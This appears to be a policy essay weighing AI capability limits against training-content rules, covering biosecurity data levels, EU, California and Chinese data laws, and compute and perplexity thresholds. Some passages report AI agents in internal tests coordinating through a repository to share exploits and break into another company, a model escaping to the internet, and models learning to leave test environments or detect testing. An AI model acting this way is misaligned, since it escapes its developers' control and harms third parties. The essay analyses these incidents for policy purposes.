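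Supporters of limits can reply that both models already exist, and a limit that starts now would not take them away. The Swedish mammography trial supports their case more strongly. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The software marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women.

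The trial mainly measured how many cancers doctors diagnosed between screenings, after a mammogram had missed them. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial did not show that AI reduces these cancers. It did show, narrowly, that AI is no more than 20% worse, the limit the researchers had set. Earlier results from the same trial showed 44% less reading work, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. Lund University points out that breast radiologists are in short supply.

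The women joined the trial between April 2021 and December 2022, so the software is older than GPT-4, and no limit on frontier models would have affected it. The trial took time because the women had to be recruited and then followed for two years, and a more capable model would not have made that faster.

Mathematics gives opponents of limits a better example. In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had stood since 1859. Earlier models had not produced a proof, however widely they were used. The proof also unnerved many people in the industry (Kahn, 2026), which illustrates the problem with limiting capability, since the skill that might find a cure is hard to separate from the skill that worries supporters of limits.

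The benefits lost to a limit therefore depend on its design. A permanent ceiling would prevent every discovery that needs a stronger model. Hospitals would lose very little in the short run under Amodei's waiting period, which doesn't delay sales, but future models would arrive somewhat later.

### Adapting to AI as to earlier technologies

Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society while people remained in charge of them. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them and adopting those products, and they argue that different things limit the speed of each step. Before a hospital can use a new model, for example, somebody has to build a product around it, change how the staff work and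 satisfy the regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the large economic effects to take decades, even if the methods improve quickly. They also consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent.

Misuse needs a separate argument, because an attacker can skip all the slow steps. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who raised AI's dangers in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). It argues that the danger from a new capability depends on whether it helps attackers or defenders more, and that society can shift the balance through resilience, its capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

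Opponents of capability limits draw their best evidence from computer security. Software worms once caused billions of dollars in damage, and the response was to pay people who reported flaws, improve operating systems and patch faster, rather than restrict access to computers. Later, programmers built automatic tools that find flaws at a scale no person can match. Anyone could download them, and defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. In biology, a would-be attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI.

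A limit on capability relies on a single chokepoint. Narayanan and Kapoor say that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions can provide a delay of a few months at most. If no one invests in defence during those months, the damage will be greater when the restriction fails.

Some opponents of limiting capability do not expect the AI transition to be smooth by default. They point out that fifteen-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites in the early years of the internet, and they accept that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. They also concede that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run.

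Narayanan has since added a larger qualification. In a July 2026 talk, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he said the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it. Many supporters of limits worry about this discontinuity, so they could accept most of the framework and still want a speed limit on AI that builds AI.

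The economic evidence of 2026 mostly fits the framework. Linford (2026), in *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage*, reports that the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, found that profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker had stayed flat across 493 companies outside the seven largest technology firms. Flat revenue per worker is what one would expect if companies were slow to use AI. Flat margins alone would prove little, since competition can lead companies to pass gains on to customers.

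The security evidence fits this argument less well. The July break-in at Hugging Face began inside OpenAI's own tests, so it did not depend on customers adopting anything. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, describes a talk in which OpenAI researchers traced the break-in to early May. Agents struggling with security tasks had begun leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository, which grew into a kind of message board for sharing partial exploits and dividing up the work. Society can adapt to harms as they appear only if somebody notices them, and this one developed for weeks.

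OpenAI responded by strengthening its safeguards, but in September another internal model exploited a network misconfiguration and gained limited access to the internet. The company then paused some training and strengthened its safeguards again. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) treats these incidents as a reason for concrete security rules, many of which he calls basic hygiene. He is sceptical of limits and would rather apply existing law to particular uses, industry by industry. A supporter of limits would say that a company that had to strengthen its safeguards twice in one summer should not be training a stronger model yet.

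In the computer-security precedent, defenders benefited from automatic tools because they could repair the flaws the tools found, which may no longer hold. In an October headline in Linford's newsletter, Altman says defenders can no longer patch all the bugs. In *AI #195* (2026), Mowshowitz describes another rise in cyber incidents in mid-November and says some operators blamed outages on the rush to patch. If models find flaws faster than people can fix them, open access to those models may favour attackers for a while.

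Adaptation also takes time. RAND, a research organisation, reports that among companies already expanding their use of AI, only one in five told the consultancy Deloitte that it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Laws take even longer. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* points out that ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but California's SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, did not pass until September 2025. The article was criticising Amodei's plan to begin with transparency and add binding rules later, but the delay is just as much a problem for people who would rely on resilience.

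Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that decades of accumulating vetoes and procedure have weakened the US government. They also write that resilience, the policy they prefer, requires it to pass laws, find money and coordinate many agencies. Their policy therefore depends on the government becoming good at things they say it does badly. A capability limit would need competent officials too, though fewer of them, and a president could impose one without Congress, which Narayanan and Kapoor see as part of the problem with it.

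Some opponents of limiting AI capability make a strong case for resilience but a weaker case against all limits. They rank voluntary testing before release as a mild intervention and say it could give defenders time to prepare. A short limit on capability would do the same if someone used the time to secure hospitals.

### The power to refuse

Someone would have to decide which models a limit covers, judge whether each one passes, and refuse those that don't. Opponents fear that a few officials would make these decisions in consultation with the largest companies, and they could point to a similar case in August 2026.

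In June, President Trump ordered officials to develop a framework for reviewing frontier models. On 4 August the White House presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. The administration does not plan to publish it. Nolan pieced together its contents from other reports and from people familiar with the process. It covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, although one person familiar with the briefing said it defines neither term clearly. A developer may hand over such a model for up to 30 days before release, and even its own staff may have limited access during that time. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, and officials may classify the tests used to decide.

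Open-weight models appear to be exempt, and their developers disagree about whether this helps them. Some think the exemption helps companies catch up because they face fewer obstacles. Others expect customers to prefer closed models that they can describe as government-approved. Smaller developers don't know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Critics who want stronger rules also objected. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favours enforceable federal rules, said a rulebook that only technology companies know "doesn't work". Representative Lori Trahan argued that oversight belongs in a civilian agency where people can see and question it.

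The framework is voluntary and sets no ceiling on capability, so it is only indirect evidence about limits. It does show that officials and large companies will readily settle the terms in private. But publishing the terms and having a civilian regulator would answer most of the complaints about secrecy, and two of the three critics want more regulation.

Open-weight models would still be a problem for a capability limit. OpenAI's founders suggested in 2023 that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a significant threshold without licences or audits. If a regulator froze capability at the level of the best closed model, the limit would at first affect only a handful of rich companies. It would also restrict small open-weight developers once they reached that level, which would take only months if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the gap between open and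 closed models. Exempting open-weight developers would make the limit pointless, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of extraordinary measures to say where they would stop, such as whether they would restrict open-weight models, require approval for every release, or control where researchers may travel. If supporters can't answer, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the demands to grow as the technology advances. The request is fair, and some proposals for limits are too vague to meet it.

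Supporters of limits answer that power is concentrating anyway. A few companies already decide what the strongest models may do, and they can keep the best ones for themselves. People can challenge a published rule in court or vote out the politicians who wrote it, but they have much less influence over a company's private decisions. This reply holds for a public rule under a civilian agency, but not for anything like the August framework.

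### How much inspectors would have to watch

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, explained why OpenAI was building superintelligence despite the risks. They argued that the potential gains were enormous, the cost of building it was falling every year and the number of organisations trying was growing rapidly, so stopping it would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail.

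By November 2026, OpenAI's leaders were themselves proposing limits, measured by perplexity. In September, Pachocki had already urged governments to make international coordination on AI a top priority. The novelist Robin Sloan, who quoted him in *Pacing consensus* (2026), thought this would be a challenge.

This is a smaller reversal than the quotation suggests. The 2023 document objected to stopping superintelligence altogether, but it also proposed that developers might agree to cap the yearly growth of capability, and that an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, should inspect any project above a threshold. It said that tracking computing power and energy would help a great deal. The change is that OpenAI now treats limits as urgent, though it was more specific about inspectors in 2023 than in its statement of November 2026.

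The surveillance objection still matters for a lasting limit. Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on enriched uranium and plutonium, which few people can obtain. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI has no such ingredient and that the closest equivalent is advanced chips, whose manufacture is dominated by a single Taiwanese company. Narayanan and Kapoor note that even with uranium to track, nonproliferation has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

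Chips are a usable chokepoint as long as training a frontier model takes a vast data centre. But if better methods halved the compute needed for a model like Tern every year, its 6 × 10^25 operations would fall to about 2 × 10^24 after five years. Inspectors would then have to watch many ordinary sites instead of a few giant ones, and eventually perhaps anyone with a roomful of chips. A permanent ban on superintelligence would run into this problem, but a waiting period for the leading companies might not, because inspectors could stay inside those companies.

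Some opponents accept that kind of inspection. Lorica would give independent evaluators access to internal models and safety procedures, and considers short delays for safety testing a reasonable compromise. But he doubts that anyone can define a ban on recursive self-improvement well enough to enforce it.

### Who has to prove what

Opponents say that people who want to restrict an activity should first show that it does harm. Narayanan and Kapoor offer a more careful version of this argument. They list three signs that an intervention is extraordinary: it addresses harms that people expect but have not yet seen, it restricts people who are not directly responsible for those harms, and it bypasses the normal lawmaking process. A measure with more of these features needs a stronger justification.

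One objection to Amodei's proposed speed limit is that it acts mainly on anticipated harm, although the July incident was real. If Congress passed the limit, it would go through the normal process. Whether it restricts the wrong people depends on the danger. A developer is at most indirectly to blame when a criminal uses its model to attack a hospital, but it is the responsible party when its model escapes from its own test and breaks into another company. The objection that a limit restricts the wrong people therefore counts against limits meant to prevent misuse, and hardly at all against limits meant to prevent loss of control.

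In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) argues that the burden of proof has shifted to sceptics. They could once assume that AI was unable to do a given task until somebody showed otherwise. After so many demonstrations, theahura thinks they should have to explain why AI cannot go on to do everything a person can. The argument is persuasive about capability, but it does not show that a capable system would be dangerous or that limiting its capability would make it less so. A sceptic can accept every forecast about capability and still ask for evidence on both points.

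The disagreement is partly about which mistake would be worse. Suppose a year's delay loses one unit of benefit and losing control of AI would do 200 units of harm. The delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of losing control by more than half a percentage point. If the harm were larger, an even smaller reduction would be enough, so opponents are right to distrust a calculation that could justify almost any restriction. Neither side can say how much a delay would lower the chance of losing control. *AI as Normal Technology* does not quantify its probabilities, but it recommends that governments treat reducing this uncertainty as a goal in its own right.

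Supporters of capability limits often add that a government can lift an unnecessary limit, but nobody can undo a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments give up new powers so readily, though the examples they give from earlier technologies are mixed. The US government once controlled the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some, but courts and later officials rolled those restrictions back. But after terrorists began using dynamite, the FBI's surveillance grew and the country accepted it. Lawmakers could make a rollback more likely by writing an expiry date into any capability limit, so that its supporters would have to justify it again at each renewal.

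## The case for governing training content instead

Both sides of the dispute over limits treat a model's capability as one quantity that either grows or stops growing. People who would govern training content instead treat it as many separate abilities, most of them useful and a few dangerous, and they think developers can leave out the dangerous ones. If they are right, nobody has to weigh a year's delay against the risk of a catastrophe, because models can keep improving at everything else.

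### The argument in four steps

1. What a model knows, and to some extent how it behaves, comes from its training content.
2. A small part of that content carries much of the danger.
3. Developers can remove this part, or add better material, without losing much general ability.
4. Models can therefore become safer without a ceiling on their capability.

There is good evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that developers find it hard to remove afterwards (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). Most current safeguards leave that knowledge in place. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests or add a separate program that blocks them, but users get round both with carefully worded prompts. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*,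 propose shaping what the model learns instead, since a prompt cannot bring out knowledge the model never had.

Controlling what goes into training data matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can switch off its filters and train away its refusals. Restoring knowledge left out of training is possible but harder, because the user has to find the missing material and train the model on it. Casper and colleagues concede that enough retraining undoes any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make that retraining laborious.

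The claim that the danger is concentrated is strongest in biology. According to *BioTIER* (2026), which sorts biological knowledge by risk, only a tiny fraction of the field concerns obtaining dangerous pathogens, evading biosecurity measures or engineering agents that could cause a pandemic. Dangerous computer code is much harder to separate from the rest.

Rathi and Radford removed most medical knowledge from small models with no noticeable loss in other subjects. If the same holds at Tern's size, its makers could leave out the most dangerous virology and still sell an excellent programming assistant. They would have little reason to fight a rule that required this, whereas a ceiling on compute would threaten their whole business. But the conclusion in step 4 only covers dangers that come from particular knowledge, and the two sides disagree about whether those are the main dangers.

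### More often a complement than a substitute

Most researchers who work on training content offer it as one safeguard among several. The broadest evidence is the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It treats data filters as one layer of defence. It recommends filters against biological and chemical weapons and against child sexual abuse material, and describes data curation as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove from an open-weight model. For cyber misuse, it recommends harder tests of hacking ability, faster patching and shared reporting of incidents, but not data filters.

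Other works also treat data controls as one safeguard among several. Casper and colleagues count data curation as one of five kinds of technical safeguard for open-weight models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) lists it alongside restricted access, screening of prompts and outputs, and unlearning (training a finished model to lose particular knowledge). Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, think data controls may be among the most effective measures, but expect them to work best with other tools.

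Rathi and Radford come closest to proposing a replacement, but they want to replace the safeguards that developers add after training. None of these works argues that content rules would make capability limits unnecessary. That position requires combining their findings with the case against limits, and the combined argument is less well supported than either part.

Bloomfield and colleagues support a more modest version of this proposal. They argue that if governments controlled the data needed to retrain an open biology model for harm, publishing the model would be less worrying. A rule on data would then replace a restriction on release, but only for this danger from biology models. This seems much easier to defend than replacing capability limits in general with rules on data.

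### What content rules could require

The simplest rule is to exclude the most dangerous material. *BioTIER* defines a very small set of the highest-risk topics that developers would keep out of training data and that general-purpose models would refuse to discuss.

Suppose the makers of Tern filter their training data. They train a classifier, a program that scores each document for hazard, and run it over all 20 trillion tokens. A low cut-off throws away harmless lectures on influenza, while a high one lets some dangerous protocols through. The classifier also has to work in every language on the web. Casper and colleagues note that a developer may discover a faulty filter only at the end of a long training run and then have to start again.

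Exclusion by one developer leaves the material on the web, where other people can use it to retrain that developer's model. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore restrict the most dangerous datasets at their source. They propose five biosecurity data levels, or BDLs, with stricter controls as the risk rises:

| Level | Data | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Anyone |
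| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Users with managed access, subject to logging and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Data on how viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Users with accredited identities and hardware keys |
| BDL-3 | Data on what makes viruses that are likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Users with approval for a specific purpose, inside a secure computing environment |
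| BDL-4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that are worse than known natural strains in spread, severity or immune evasion | Users who have passed advance screening, inside a secure environment with the closest monitoring |

In a secure environment, scientists send their code to the data and take away only results that pass a check. Nobody could export the raw weights of a model trained there on the most hazardous material. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way, but such systems have not yet had to support very large training runs.

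An independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, would write the rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would also bind private laboratories, unlike many earlier American rules on risky research, which applied only to institutions with government grants.

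Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. Bloomfield and colleagues say only that researchers at the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists debated the safety of genetic engineering, endorsed data controls in general. So the principle has wide support, but it is less clear how many of the researchers would back the framework's five levels.

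The proposal covers only newly created data, so data already online would stay there. It also assumes that a model needs both a virus's genetic sequence and laboratory measurements of what the virus does before it can help design a more dangerous one. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models predict from sequences alone how well a virus will reproduce. If sequences turn out to be enough in general, most of the protection at the higher levels would apply to the wrong data.

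The data levels are not mainly aimed at frontier models either. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who co-wrote the framework, told Axios that the concern was specialised models that learn from DNA instead of text, not off-the-shelf ChatGPT or Claude. But the two kinds of model are becoming harder to separate. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) points out that scientists are combining biological models with general-purpose reasoning models and agents. A frontier model trained without dangerous virology content could still operate a specialised model trained on a lot of it.

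A developer can also add material to pretraining, such as thousands of stories in which an AI admits a mistake or asks permission before doing something risky. Casper and colleagues think training data can shape a model's tendencies as well as its knowledge. So far, though, the results are less encouraging for tendencies than for knowledge. Filtering out whole scientific fields seems to protect a model more durably than filtering to reduce toxicity or willingness to answer harmful requests.

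Finally, developers can keep records of where their data came from. A Chinese standard on training data adopted in April 2025 requires a source label on every sample, with details such as web addresses and dataset names, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards*. If a dataset turns out to be dangerous, the labels let a developer find out which of its models were trained on it, though they do not make a model safer.

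### Existing rules

The European Union, California and China all have rules on training content, but none of those rules was written mainly to prevent the dangers in this debate.

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model on the European market to publish a summary of its training content, even if the model is open-weight. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form. Tern's makers would tick the box for more than 10 trillion tokens of text. They would name each public dataset that made up more than 3% of the public data they used in the same medium. For web pages they had collected themselves, they would list the top 10% of domain names by volume of content. If they had trained Tern on the outputs of another company's model, they would have to name that model. They could keep the exact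 mixture secret, and for licensed data they would only have to say that licences existed and which media they covered.

The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement due to begin a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market into compliance. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

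The European Commission lists copyright as the main purpose, followed by data protection, non-discrimination, research and fair competition. Developers must describe in general terms how they removed illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and works used without permission. Tern's makers could train it on every published paper about how viruses spread and still comply if they filled in the form accurately. The AI Act separately requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose.

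California's law mostly protects consumers and copyright holders. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* lists twelve kinds of information that developers must publish, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, and whether the data contain copyrighted works or personal information. Systems built for national security and available only to federal bodies are exempt, although they may well have the most hazardous training content.

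Elon Musk's company xAI challenged even this fairly light law in court on 29 December 2025, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block the law because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). The case then went to the Ninth Circuit appeals court. Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) by CAIDP, a nonprofit that supports the law. A rule about what developers must leave out of their training data would probably provoke a bigger constitutional challenge than this requirement to summarize datasets.

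Of the three sets of rules, only China's has a numerical test for what training data may contain. The test is in the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. A company must sample each source before collecting from it, and may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It must sample again after collection, then filter everything that remains. Assessors then review at least 4,000 randomly chosen items for each medium, such as text or video, and at least 96% must be acceptable. They also run an automatic check on at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that must pass.

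The standard lists 31 risks. The first eight are violations of "socialist core values", beginning with incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system. The rest cover discrimination, commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, harm to personal rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine. None mentions biological weapons or hacking, although broad entries on national security and legally prohibited content could cover both.

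The numerical tests would be a poor defence against dangerous knowledge in any case. Suppose one document in a million in Tern's training content explains how to make a virus spread more easily. A random sample of 4,000 documents has about a 0.4% chance of including one, and the company would pass even then, because the standard allows 160 bad items. Sampling makes sense for checking the general tone of the training content, but finding rare and dangerous knowledge requires a search of every document. The standard does require companies to filter everything, but reaching the 96% pass mark is little evidence that they caught the rare cases.

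Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which translates these standards, concludes that they reflect Chinese leaders' concern about output that the Communist Party finds objectionable. In its *Translation Snapshot* (2025), CSET also doubts that companies racing to release new models will follow the standards closely. Exclusions meant to prevent a catastrophe, such as those in *BioTIER*, are still proposals or voluntary practice.

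### Who decides what a model may not know

Critics of content rules can point to China as a warning. Filters for pathogen protocols and for political dissent use the same tools, such as keyword lists, classifiers and spot checks, so a government that has one filter can easily build the other. China's standard calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least once a week. "Safety" can also be defined broadly. In the draft of China's companion standard on training data, it covers both people's physical safety and the censorship of content that criticises Party rule or shows China in an unflattering light, according to CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*.

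Excluding documents from training would be milder than banning a book, because people could still read them elsewhere. But at least 700 million people were using the leading AI systems every week by early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues in the International AI Safety Report, and an omission is harder to notice than a refusal. When Tern refuses a question, the user knows that somebody decided to restrict the answer, but if its makers removed the subject before training, Tern will just seem ignorant or confidently give a wrong answer.

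The best reply is to keep the list short and the procedure open. Bloomfield and colleagues want technically precise rules, a neutral body to apply them, and a right of appeal, partly because American committees have taken months to handle requests for genetic data and given reasons that scientists found unclear. Their case is also stronger because developers already make such choices in private. Pannu told Axios that, without expert guidance, some frontier developers are making their "best guess" about which viral data to exclude.

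Disclosure would help people notice when a list grows. In a brief supporting transparency in the California case, described in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight Institute argues that large companies control what the public can learn about how these systems work. California's law is better than the EU's on this point. It requires developers to state whether they cleaned or modified their data and for what purpose, while the European template leaves out ordinary data selection. A developer that dropped a political topic from its training data would have to disclose something in California, though perhaps only in vague terms.

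These replies work for a short list of pathogen topics. They get weaker as the list grows to cover extremism or misinformation, where reasonable people disagree about what belongs on it. Capability limits have an advantage here, because a regulator who caps training compute has a great deal of power over companies but never has to decide which facts to keep out of training data.

### Knowledge that doctors and defenders need

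The knowledge that helps someone make a pathogen more dangerous also helps other people make vaccines. According to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), developers who want to exclude it may have to drop large amounts of data. The most competitive systems, including those that help doctors make decisions, start from models trained on enormous volumes of general data, so a company that excludes too much will have a worse medical product than its rivals.

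The COVID-19 pandemic shows how restricting data could hinder the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) considers how the data levels might have applied in early 2020. Scientists shared the first genome openly on 10 January. Within weeks, researchers around the world were studying how the virus attaches to human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech used such data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Many of those studies might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4.

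Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. But in January 2020 nobody knew how significant the COVID-19 outbreak was, and an expert panel would have had to decide before the evidence was in. To avoid delay, a rule could lift restrictions automatically whenever doctors find a new virus spreading between people, and let the panel reimpose them later. Vaccine makers would then have the data when they need it most, but so would anyone who wanted to make the virus more dangerous.

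Beyond the tiny set of research that developers would exclude, *BioTIER* defines a wider set of dual-use research for models that only legitimate scientists can use. There might be one version of Tern for the public and another for virologists who have passed a check. The second would cost money to build, somebody would have to run the checks, and its weights would be worth stealing, but a hospital or a vaccine laboratory would lose little.

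This reply assumes that narrow exclusion works, but some evidence suggests it doesn't. Casper and colleagues reviewed the experiments and concluded that removing an entire scientific or engineering field from the training data can build a durable safeguard, but that removing more niche scientific topics does not. If that holds up, developers may be unable to stop a determined user without also removing material that doctors need.

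The tradeoff is worse in computer security, where attack and defence require the same skill. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can limit an ability so closely tied to a beneficial one. Content rules are therefore least useful against incidents like the July break-in.

### Dangers that come from no particular text

The vulnerability that OpenAI's agents used in July was previously unknown, so no document could have described it and no list of banned documents would have covered it. The agents combined general programming skill with persistence, and developers want both.

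Models can also pick up abilities from very little data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from stray phrases in English documents. Casper and colleagues ask whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved as harmless, and say that nobody has a theory good enough to predict this. Reinforcement learning makes the problem harder because a model can discover by trial and error that leaving its test environment earns a high score. It learns this from the scoring, so there is no text to remove.

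Supporters of content governance reply that developers could leave descriptions of their own tests and monitoring systems out of the training data, so that a model has less information about how people monitor it. Developers could also add examples of good conduct, although Pachocki's worry that hard training could erode good dispositions applies here. They could also treat reinforcement learning tasks as training content and govern those. The EU's summary offers some precedent, since it has to cover data from every stage of training.

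A rule on training tasks might well help. For example, it could forbid a company from training Tern on exercises that reward breaking out of a controlled environment. But Tern might learn the same skills from ordinary programming tasks, so a regulator who wanted to be sure it didn't learn them would have to restrict those tasks too. The rule's supporters would then be limiting Tern's capabilities indirectly.

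The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, likewise calls for measures to deal with loss of control: tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, secure access for independent evaluators, and clear red lines based on a model's tendency and ability to undermine human control. Those red lines apply whatever material the model learned from, so someone has to be able to measure both the tendency and the ability.

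## Whether capability can be measured well enough to limit it

Nobody can measure general ability directly, so any capability limit needs a proxy. The main candidates are the compute used in training, the model's error in predicting text, its benchmark scores, and its results on tests for dangerous skills. A proxy fails if it allows a dangerous model or blocks a harmless one. It may also work well for researchers for years and then fail once companies have a reason to manipulate it, a problem economists call Goodhart's law.

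### Training compute

Lawmakers have mostly relied on compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A developer who crosses any of these thresholds takes on extra duties but may continue training. Tern, at 6 × 10^25 operations, would exceed the EU threshold but not California's.

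Some of the strongest models also fall below California's threshold of 10^26 operations. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. The figure covers both pretraining and post-training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of the models. Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in any single run.

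Training methods keep getting more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, if a model takes 10^26 operations to train today, an equally capable one will take 10^26 ÷ 6², or about 2.8 × 10^24, in two years, which is below both the European and Californian thresholds.

A schedule for lowering the threshold could easily be based on the wrong rate of efficiency improvement. If efficiency improved threefold a year, today's threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to 1.1 × 10^25 after two years to keep pace. If it improved tenfold a year, the threshold would have to fall to 10^24. A schedule that assumed sixfold gains would be too strict by a factor of four in the first case and too lax by a factor of almost three in the second.

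Since June, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes it trains models more efficiently, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Companies rarely ask for rules that would cover more of their own models. But sixfold yearly gains in training efficiency would offset a tenfold cut in the threshold in only about fifteen months.

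A count of operations in one training run also leaves out much of the compute behind a model, including what developers use for experiments and for generating synthetic data. For this reason, Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. That supports limiting the total compute a company uses for research, as the AI Futures Project proposes, more than limiting each run. A limit on the total would be harder to evade by finding a better way to train a single model, though better methods would still let companies do more with the same compute each year.

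### Log-perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposes measuring what a model learned instead of what its developer spent. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), he argues that modern AI mostly harnesses the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a program to compress a very large body of data. Compressing text is mathematically equivalent to predicting it, because a good predictor needs to store only its mistakes, so he would track how well a model predicts.

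Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is a model's average error in predicting the next token of a text it has not seen:

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

N is the number of tokens in the text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e^L, and a lower score is better. Suppose a model gives the four correct tokens in a text probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, so their average, L, is about 0.83 and the perplexity is about 2.3. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens.

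Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on a sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and the score had fallen to about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to make breakthroughs in mathematics. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at scores between 0.68 and 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be and that developers may not be testing for them.

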